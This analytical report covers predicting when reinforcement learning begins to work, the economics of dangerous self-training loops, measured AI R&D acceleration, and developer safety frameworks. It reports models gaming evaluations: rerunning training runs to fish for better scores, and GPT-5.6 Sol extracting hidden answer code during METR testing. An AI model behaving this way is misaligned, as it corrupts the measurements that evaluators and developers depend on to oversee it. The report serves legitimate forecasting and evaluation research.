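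Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. The strength of the rank correlation (how closely two orderings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement) rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with the most. Models with more pretraining tokens also improved faster, with a correlation of 0.84 between the speed of improvement and the logarithm of the number of tokens. The number of parameters had a smaller effect. The researchers also repeatedly fitted the formula to all the runs but one, and each time used it to predict the remaining run's training curve from the model's pretraining loss. The predictions were good.

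To check whether this held outside chess, they pretrained a language model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematics. They took 14 checkpoints, starting at 10 billion tokens, and gave each the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Again, lower loss predicted a higher final score, and longer pretraining predicted faster improvement.

None of this seems likely to predict performance across a threshold. A rank correlation depends only on order, so it would be perfect even if five successively better models scored 1, 2, 3, 60 and 61 percent after training. The researchers also fitted the formula only to puzzles of medium difficulty, leaving out the hardest level, which the models rarely solved, and the easiest, where scores were close to the maximum.

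The formula also assumes that the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of computation, but a run near a threshold has a long plateau followed by a jump. In the earlier two-answer calculation, the model that started at 0.1 percent reached 0.2 percent after 501 units of time and 1 percent after 905. A straight line through those points, with time on a logarithmic scale, predicts about 1.3 percent after 1,100 units, but the actual value is 98.7 percent.

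The hard chess puzzles give another reason not to rely on averages. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On harder ones, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move the model already favored while the correct move stayed outside the top three. Pretraining loss can predict the average over many puzzles without predicting which of these outcomes will occur on a given puzzle.

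### Extending a run that has started

Once a run is under way, its own early results help predict the rest. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted S-shaped curves to the start of a run and successfully predicted its performance up to 100,000 GPU-hours. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the curve as

$$r_C = r_0 + \frac{A-r_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

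where $r_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed for half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steep the rise is.

Early in the run, when $C$ is much smaller than $C_{\text{mid}}$, the gain is approximately $(A-r_0)(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$. A high ceiling that is far away then looks the same as a low one that is closer. Here are two runs that start at zero, with $B$ = 1:

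| Computation | Ceiling 30%, midpoint 1,000 | Ceiling 60%, midpoint 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.297% | 0.299% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| 10,000 | 27% | 50% |

No realistic measurement at the first point could distinguish the two runs. The chess researchers had a similar problem and used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling.

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that small runs accurately predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times as much computation in two environments, including Craftax, a game similar to Minecraft. The predictions were much more accurate for a variant of the Elo rating used in chess than for average reward. In Craftax, though, the best model size for a given amount of computation didn't follow a steady trend, so a good overall fit can hide irregularities.

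### Choosing between fine-tuned models

Developers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to produce several versions of a model, then apply reinforcement learning to the one with the highest score. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) show in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that this version may not score highest after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. For Llama-3-8B, scores after SFT explained only 43 percent of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning.

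One reason was repetition. Training on the same examples eight times gave a higher score after supervised fine-tuning than training on them twice, but a lower score after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning only on short solutions also tended to raise scores quickly and leave less room for later improvement. With Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning raised the score substantially, but more fine-tuning made the final result worse.

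Two other measurements predicted the final order better. One was the model's loss on held-out SFT examples, which rises when a model has overfitted. The other was pass@64. The table shows the rank correlation between each measurement and the score after reinforcement learning:

| Comparison | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different amounts of SFT | Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
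| Different amounts of SFT | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Different SFT examples | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Different SFT examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

An example shows why pass@64 might help. Suppose one model always solves 40 percent of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30 percent of the time. The first has the higher pass@1, but GRPO can't teach it anything because all its samples for a given problem get the same reward. The second can learn from every problem, and its pass@64 is almost 100 percent. Bansal and colleagues found that pretraining checkpoints with a higher pass@k usually also had a higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

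Kang and colleagues compared versions of models that could already solve many of the problems. Their measurements can rank such versions without any reinforcement learning, but predicting scores requires trial runs on a few of them. Very weak models could all have a pass@64 of zero, even if some would improve with reinforcement learning and others wouldn't.

### Which problems will improve

An average score can be predictable even when the results on individual problems are not. Duan (2026), in *What Will Post-Training Fix?*, tested how predictable the individual results are. The study used 18 post-trained versions of two 1.5-billion-parameter models, most of them released by other groups. Eight were versions of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ten were versions of Qwen2.5-Math. Duan tested them on competition problems that the base model solved at least once but in no more than about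 10 percent of attempts.

A weak prediction might mean that the signal is poor or that the result is mostly chance. To separate the two, Duan split the runs on each base model into halves and measured how well their average gains agreed. If the halves correlate at $r$, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average over all runs:

$$R = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

No signal available before training should correlate with that average at more than $\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the reliability. Duan calls this limit the *noise ceiling*. For example, a correlation of 0.68 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.81 and a ceiling of 0.9. The measured ceilings were close to 0.9 for both base models, so runs from different groups largely improved on the same problems. But those problems depended on the base model, and the two models' gains correlated at only 0.25.

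Signals available beforehand explained only 30 percent of the predictable variation for one base model and 24 percent for the other. The base model's own success rate explained about 4 percent for the first model and 10 percent for the second. The best single signal was how often a larger model from the same family solved a problem, and adding the other signals didn't improve the prediction. Labels for topic, number of steps and similar features explained only 2 percent.

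The gains from one earlier run by a different group predicted a new run's gains better than all the other signals combined, with correlations of 0.52 and 0.34 for the two base models, compared with 0.33 and 0.17. Part of this advantage comes from measuring both runs' gains against the same estimate of the base model's success rate, so an error in the estimate shifts both gains the same way. With separate estimates, the correlations fell to 0.37 and 0.28, still above the 0.28 and 0.21 for the best alternative. Most of the variation in any single run was specific to that run.

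Duan also found that final accuracy was about twice as predictable as the gain from training, because a model that starts out better on a problem usually ends up better too. The high correlations in the chess study and in Kang and colleagues' experiments are therefore weaker evidence that the gain can be forecast, since both are correlations with final scores.

None of this applies directly to a model below a threshold. Duan left out every problem that the base model never solved, and the best predictor requires someone to have already trained the same base model successfully. The related method in *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) has the same limitation, because it predicts the result of training on a new reward by combining the output probabilities of models already trained with reinforcement learning on other rewards.

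### Small trial runs

When no earlier run exists, a developer can do a short one first. In *Beyond Solvability*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,048 mathematics problems and compared it with a model from a short run on a random subset. The model from the short run predicted how often the fully trained model would solve each problem, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Because this is a prediction of final accuracy, some of the correlation comes from easy problems staying easy.

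A trial run that shows no progress is harder to interpret, because a full run can look the same until shortly before it takes off. In theory, a tester could still predict the take-off. When $p$ is small, the two-answer model has $dp/dt \approx p^2$, so $1/p$ falls by about one per unit of time. A model that starts at 0.1 percent has $1/p$ = 1,000. If a trial run of 501 units brings this down to 500, extrapolating gives a take-off after about 1,000 units, close to the true 1,013.

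The tester would have to detect a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, which takes about 20,000 attempts before the trial run and as many after it. Real training may not follow such a regular path either. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues showed each problem eight times, the chance of a successful switch on new problems grew 2.5-fold after 100 steps. In runs that never repeated a problem, it fell to 0.7 times its starting value, although about six in ten of those runs later improved sharply.

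### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to use models that were still at chance to predict when larger language models would begin to do better than chance on a benchmark, given only a few examples in the prompt. They found that fine-tuning a model on the task made this happen earlier in pretraining, and that more fine-tuning data moved it earlier still. They could therefore observe the onset in small models and extrapolate to the case with almost no fine-tuning.

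The method goes like this:

1. Take checkpoints of a small model and fine-tune each on different amounts of data, $D$.
2. For each amount, find the pretraining loss $E$ at which scores begin to rise.
3. Fit the curve $E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$ to all the results together.
4. Read off the value for a $D$ as small as the number of examples in the prompt. This is the predicted onset without fine-tuning.

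Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On two benchmarks, including the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, they could predict the onset from models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach it, but on two others they needed models trained with about half. OpenAI has made predictions from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but Snell and colleagues note that these were for tasks where performance had already begun to improve.

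Snell and colleagues tested their forecasts on larger models that already existed, and they compared several forms of the curve on the same four benchmarks, so the real accuracy may be somewhat lower. They also made a forecast they couldn't check. Meta's LLaMA 2 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, scored at most 0.16 percent on APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that scores would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept using the same kind of data.

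Meta released no larger LLaMA 2 model and trained its later models on different data, so the forecast remains untested. Much smaller models have since become good at programming. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in Lin's experiment solved 25 percent of a different set of competition problems before reinforcement learning. A forecast of the required parameter count holds only if the training data stays the same.

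Later research, such as Kang and colleagues' experiments, tried to predict the results of reinforcement learning, mostly for models that could already do part of the task. Snell and colleagues' approach might still help below a threshold. A researcher could measure how few worked solutions each of several weak checkpoints needs before reinforcement learning starts to work, then extrapolate to the checkpoint that would need none. This number did depend on prior competence in Qu's experiment, where models that could already do both operations needed fewer mixed examples. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on one task may work less well when a model has to combine many skills, as an agent does.

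### Ranking the signals

For predicting whether training will start to work, the signals rank roughly as follows, with the most useful first:

| Signal | What it has predicted | Main weakness below a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successful groups | The odds of a take-off, even where most runs fail | Evidence only from small models in one puzzle world |
| Fine-tuning with different amounts of data | When scores rise above chance, two to four times ahead in computation | No test with reinforcement learning |
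| Pass@k for large *k* | Which version of a model will score highest | Often zero |
| Pretraining loss | Final scores within one family of models | Fitted where models already earned rewards |
| Early results or a small trial run | The rest of the run, or final accuracy on each problem | Little visible change before a take-off |
| Gains from an earlier run | Which problems a new run will improve | Requires a run that has already worked |
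| Pass@1 | Part of the variation in final scores | Close to zero for models that differ greatly |

The order would be different for other purposes. An earlier run best predicts which problems will improve, and pass@k is better than a count of successful groups for comparing two capable models.

None of these studies contains a forecast that researchers recorded before a model crossed a threshold and then tested, which would be the strongest evidence. Chakma and colleagues made two accurate predictions in advance, but these were about how closely two lists of hard problems would agree. Snell and colleagues published their forecast for APPS before any crossing, but the model needed to test it doesn't exist. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculate that if the right switch were ten times rarer than in their longest runs, half of all runs would take off with about 40 times the normal budget,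 but they haven't run that experiment.

Researchers could test a forecast of the threshold on a series of closely spaced pretraining checkpoints. They could measure only the early checkpoints, then publish the point at which they expect a given method to start working with a given budget, and in what share of runs. They could then train the later checkpoints with that method to check the forecast.

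## When dangerous training loops become viable

Forecasting a threshold matters most when the skill in question could do serious harm. The usual examples are breaking into computer systems, helping to make biological weapons, and AI research itself, which could speed up everything else. One argument that evaluators would get some warning runs as follows:

1. A verifier can score attempts at the dangerous task, so a model can learn from its own attempts.
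2. A model below some level of competence can't learn the task this way.
3. Competence rises from one model to the next by amounts that evaluators can measure.
4. Evaluators can therefore see the training loop coming before it works.

The conclusion also depends on two unstated premises, that somebody takes the measurements often enough and that the people who would act on the results see them.

### Scoring the task

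*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the signals that self-improving systems use, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's self-assessment at the bottom. Systems that use higher-ranked signals have shown greater improvement. Nearly all the papers study what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard, rather than the open-ended kind, in which the system also changes the standard.

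Parts of AI research can be scored. If an agent proposes a new training method, someone can train a model with it and measure the result. The OpenRSI Index, an early-stage benchmark, turns real model-development projects into tasks that fixed verifiers can score. But no verifier can score the choice of what to work on. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the central question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results.

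So the first premise holds for many parts of the job, though not for the whole. But I'm wary of taking comfort from that.

A model can acquire a skill by training on related tasks that are easy to score. For example, Yuan and colleagues' model got better at number puzzles by practicing on strings of letters. If nobody can score a task, a model can't learn the skill from scores on that task, but it may still learn it in other ways.

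When a model rarely succeeds, even a slightly inaccurate verifier can cause training to reinforce mostly mistakes. If 0.1 percent of the model's attempts succeed and the verifier wrongly passes 1 percent of the failures, only about one in eleven of the attempts that pass is a real success.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026) found behavior that such a verifier would reward. They gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method better than a strong existing one. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models then repeated nearly identical training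 runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A training loop that rewarded the best reported score would have reinforced this behavior.

### What one success costs

If an attempt costs $c$, including the cost of checking it, and succeeds with probability $p$, then the expected price of one success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

A coding attempt that costs $0.10 and works 0.1 percent of the time gives a success for every $100 spent. A research experiment that costs $1,000 and works 1 percent of the time gives one for every $100,000, although the model is ten times more reliable at it. The level of competence at which training becomes affordable therefore depends on the price of an attempt. Here is the success rate a model needs if a developer wants 100 successes for $1 million:

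| Cost per attempt | Success rate needed |
|---|---|
| $0.10 | 0.001% |
| $10 | 0.1% |
| $1,000 | 10% |
| $10,000 | 100% |

(One hundred is only a round number. How many successes a run needs before it takes off depends on the training recipe.)

Real research attempts can be at the bottom of this table or below it. OpenRSI lists 5,815 to 20,864 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, for a single run of its three sample tasks. At an assumed $2 per hour, that is about $12,000 to $42,000. A developer can avoid much of this expense by training on smaller experiments, or on pieces of the work such as fixing a bug, if what the model learns carries over to full-sized projects.

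The same arithmetic limits what evaluators can detect. Suppose the developer needs 100 successes, and an outside tester has a share $s$ of the developer's budget. By the rule of three, the tester can expect to see a success only once the model's success rate exceeds about $3/(100s)$ times the rate at which training becomes viable. With 3 percent of the budget, the tester can expect to see a success at about the point when the loop becomes viable. With 1 percent, the loop may be viable while the tester still sees only failures. To detect a success rate one tenth of the viable rate, the tester would need 30 percent of the budget. Indirect signals such as handoff tests could require a much smaller budget, but nobody has shown that they work for tasks like these.

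### Models below the threshold

The second premise holds only for a particular training recipe, since easier problems, hints and demonstrations can all help a model learn when it otherwise would not. Data from a stronger model may matter most in practice. DeepSeek's early small models made no real progress with reinforcement learning, but a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's answers did well on the same competition. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, describes developers saving the records of earlier training runs and using them in later stages such as mid-training. Whether a model is above the threshold can therefore depend on the quality of its developer's records.

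The premise is weakest for developers who are catching up, because they can copy a stronger model. The first developer to reach a skill has no such model, so it has to rely on easier problems, partial credit and human-written text.

People have written a great deal about AI research, and Owen and Bye's later tests give some idea of how much that helps a model. Two newer models had apparently memorized the SDPO paper, and in a separate test the researchers gave Fable 5 its text. None of them matched the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments went badly. Having the idea was evidently not enough, because the models still had trouble carrying it out. But nobody had trained them on the task, and hinted training has previously helped models that could get partway with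 a hint.

Before concluding that a model is too weak, an evaluator should therefore test it with the best training recipe and data a determined developer could be expected to have.

### How fast competence rises

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. The time horizon therefore doubled a little over ten times in about four years, or once every four to five months.

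A steady rise in time horizon can mean a sudden fall in the price of a success. Assume that a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any hour of a task, as in the earlier model of long solutions. A model with a horizon of $h$ hours then completes a 40-hour task with probability $0.5^{40/h}$. At $1,000 per attempt:

| Time horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour task | Price of one success |
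|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.0001% | About $1 billion |
| 4 hours | 0.1% | About $1 million |
| 8 hours | 3.1% | $32,000 |
| 16 hours | 18% | $5,700 |

Training on the task goes from impractical to practical after two doublings of the horizon, which would take about nine months at the recent pace. Evaluators could see the horizon rising throughout, so the premise still holds, but a test of the 40-hour task would show no progress for most of that time. The change would come earlier and more gradually if tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, because the model would succeed at the easy ones first.

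Model capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR struggled to set an upper limit on Opus 4.6's capabilities because the model could solve even some of METR's hardest tasks. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating attempts than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR staff also describe the measurement problem in the title of a November report, which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

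Evaluators can write longer tasks or study what agents do in real work. Both cost more than the tests they replace, and a test made of week-long tasks takes much longer to build and run. If the length of tasks that agents can complete keeps doubling every few months, such a test may be out of date soon after it is ready.

### Who sees the measurements

The most detailed outside look at AI research inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and the company then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, since developers could copy the methods described, but the redactions leave the public little means of checking METR's judgment.

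In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. An outsider who read only the public version would have thought the factor-of-2 threshold was further away.

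A developer may also measure the wrong thing. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One fault was that the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. Another was that it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

Outside access can work even with redactions. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the missing evidence mattered. OpenAI has published its own measurements and says the law should require companies to publicly track progress toward self-improving AI. But METR can examine only developers that give it access. Outsiders can test any model once it is on sale, but by then the developer may have been training its successor for months.

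### Three kinds of dangerous task

| | Cyber offense | AI research | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| How success shows | Often a machine check in an isolated test system | A measured improvement, for some tasks | Often a laboratory result |
| Cost and delay per attempt | Usually low | From low to tens of thousands of dollars | Usually high, with long waits |
| What the score may miss | Whether the skill works on unfamiliar, defended systems | Whether the question was worth asking | Whether a result holds outside the laboratory |

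Cyber offense fits the first premise best. Software can often check whether an attempt worked, attempts are easy to repeat, and ordinary programming provides a long series of easier problems. The success rate needed for training is therefore low, and this loop should become viable before the others. Defenders can use the same training to find and repair weaknesses, so developers have ordinary reasons to build it. The time for early warning may already have passed for the largest companies. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities.

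In biology, time is as much of an obstacle as money. If a laboratory check takes two weeks and training needs 50 rounds, each building on the last, the run takes almost two years, no matter how many attempts the laboratory can check at once. A developer could score some answers by computer or against published results, but the model would then learn to satisfy those checks, which may not match what happens in a laboratory. These limits make an early training loop in biology less likely, but models could still become more useful to someone with bad intentions without one, because they can learn a lot of biology from text and get better at planning and troubleshooting through training in other subjects.

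### How much AI research is already automated

In September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, the company's research organization was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. People still chose the priorities, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

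A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers tasks that agents finished with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours of human work | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours of human work | 13% | 35% |

Between August and October, the rate also varied by type of work, from 25 percent for writing the code that runs models for users to 79 percent for monitoring training runs. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise doesn't measure capability alone.

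These rates are far above any zero-reward barrier. At a 35 percent success rate, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures 97 percent of the time. The model succeeds often enough to learn from tasks like these, so training depends on whether anyone can score the attempts reliably and cheaply. OpenAI's estimates come from an automatic classifier that reads the agents' sessions, and a classifier accurate enough for statistics may still be easy for a model to fool during training. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers thought were worth giving to an agent, which excludes the ones they expected it to fail.

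METR's assessment looked at results instead of tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If the contributions simply add, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one.

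Bot Mutiny also reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life". Together with Owen and Bye's results, this suggests the acceleration so far comes mostly from AI doing more of the work surrounding the central research decisions.

Measures of activity give much larger numbers than measures of progress. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's developers were producing eight times as much code as before they had coding agents, which the company itself calls an overstatement of the real gain. The median employee in a survey put the boost to their output at four times. Thomas Kwa of METR explains how a large gain for researchers can go with a smaller one for research, which also needs compute. For example, suppose progress is proportional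 to the square root of labor multiplied by compute. Making researchers four times as productive then only doubles the pace, unless the company also buys more chips. (Kwa notes that colleagues at METR disagree with parts of the analysis.)

### Loops that sustain themselves

A training loop is viable when a round of training makes the model better at the task, but the next round may help less. In Song and colleagues' experiments, models that learned from their own judgments improved very little after the first two or three rounds. For a loop in AI research to sustain itself, each improvement would have to speed up the next one enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas.

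Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025; not the Davidson of *The Future of Facts*), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a returns parameter, $r$. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If $S$ is software efficiency and $I$ is cumulative effort, then

$$S \propto I^{\,r}$$

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Twice the efficiency allows twice as many AI researchers, so effort accumulates at a rate proportional to $S$:

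$$\frac{dI}{dt} \propto I^{\,r}$$

Progress speeds up if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{(1-r)/r}$ times as long as the previous one. If the first takes six months:

| $r$ | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 months | 59 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 3.8 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 1.5 months | 17 months |

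Eth and Davidson argue, based on past efficiency gains, that $r$ could well be above 1. Even then, the acceleration can be modest for some time. In the table, an $r$ of 1.2 saves only six months over five doublings compared with steady progress.

Critics mostly object to the assumption that effort depends only on the number of AI researchers, because research also needs chips to run experiments. If effort depends on the square root of labor multiplied by a fixed amount of experimental compute, then $dI/dt$ is proportional to $I^{\,r/2}$, and progress speeds up only if $r$ is above 2. The usual answer is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds if small experiments are a good guide to large models, but not if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full scale, because they use the efficiency gains to train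 larger models, which need larger tests.

The evidence is inconclusive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from four AI companies to estimate how well labor can replace compute. Their results suggested that labor replaces compute easily under one measure of compute, but hardly at all under another, which counted experiments near the frontier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR more recently found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Anthropic's compute is growing and people still direct the work, so its recent pace is weak evidence about $r$ on a fixed stock of chips.

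Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that could design and develop its own successor entirely by itself, and adds, "We are not there yet". A company could spend years training models to do research, and gain a lot from it, before reaching that point. It might never reach an $r$ above 1.

### What sets off the safety frameworks

The largest developers have written policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches certain levels of ability. For a training loop, it matters whether these policies are based on the model's current abilities or on those it could gain through further training.

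The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is mostly based on models' present capabilities and effects. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" means fully automated AI research, or a sustained speed-up, visible only after it has happened, in which developing a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

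Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as of September 2025, has one level for models that have already accelerated AI development substantially and one for models that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost. Its evaluations include a margin so that they flag a model that might reach a level before the next round of tests. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached, and estimates a roughly 30 percent chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027.

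Anthropic's policy is the most forward-looking. In the October 2024 version, the company already asked evaluators to estimate informally whether further training would improve a model's results before the next tests. The current threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not because of anything it had observed in current models. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had judged it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

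General forecasts of progress don't establish whether a given model can learn a given task. A safety margin based on a model's current skill works when skill rises smoothly, but it may be far too small near a threshold. A model that completes a long task once in a million attempts and one that completes it once in a thousand would both score zero on an ordinary test, though the second may be much easier to train. An evaluator could look for this difference by briefly training a copy of the model on a harmless task with the same structure and measuring how much it improves. This would measure the model's ability to learn rather than its current skill, but it would take more resources than an ordinary test, and a lack of improvement would be only weak evidence that the model can't learn the dangerous task.

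A trigger also has to change what the developer does. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning for that class of models fell by 59 percent in a week. This slowed work on the model that had caused concern, but OpenAI's researchers increased the allocation for training other models by 17 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.
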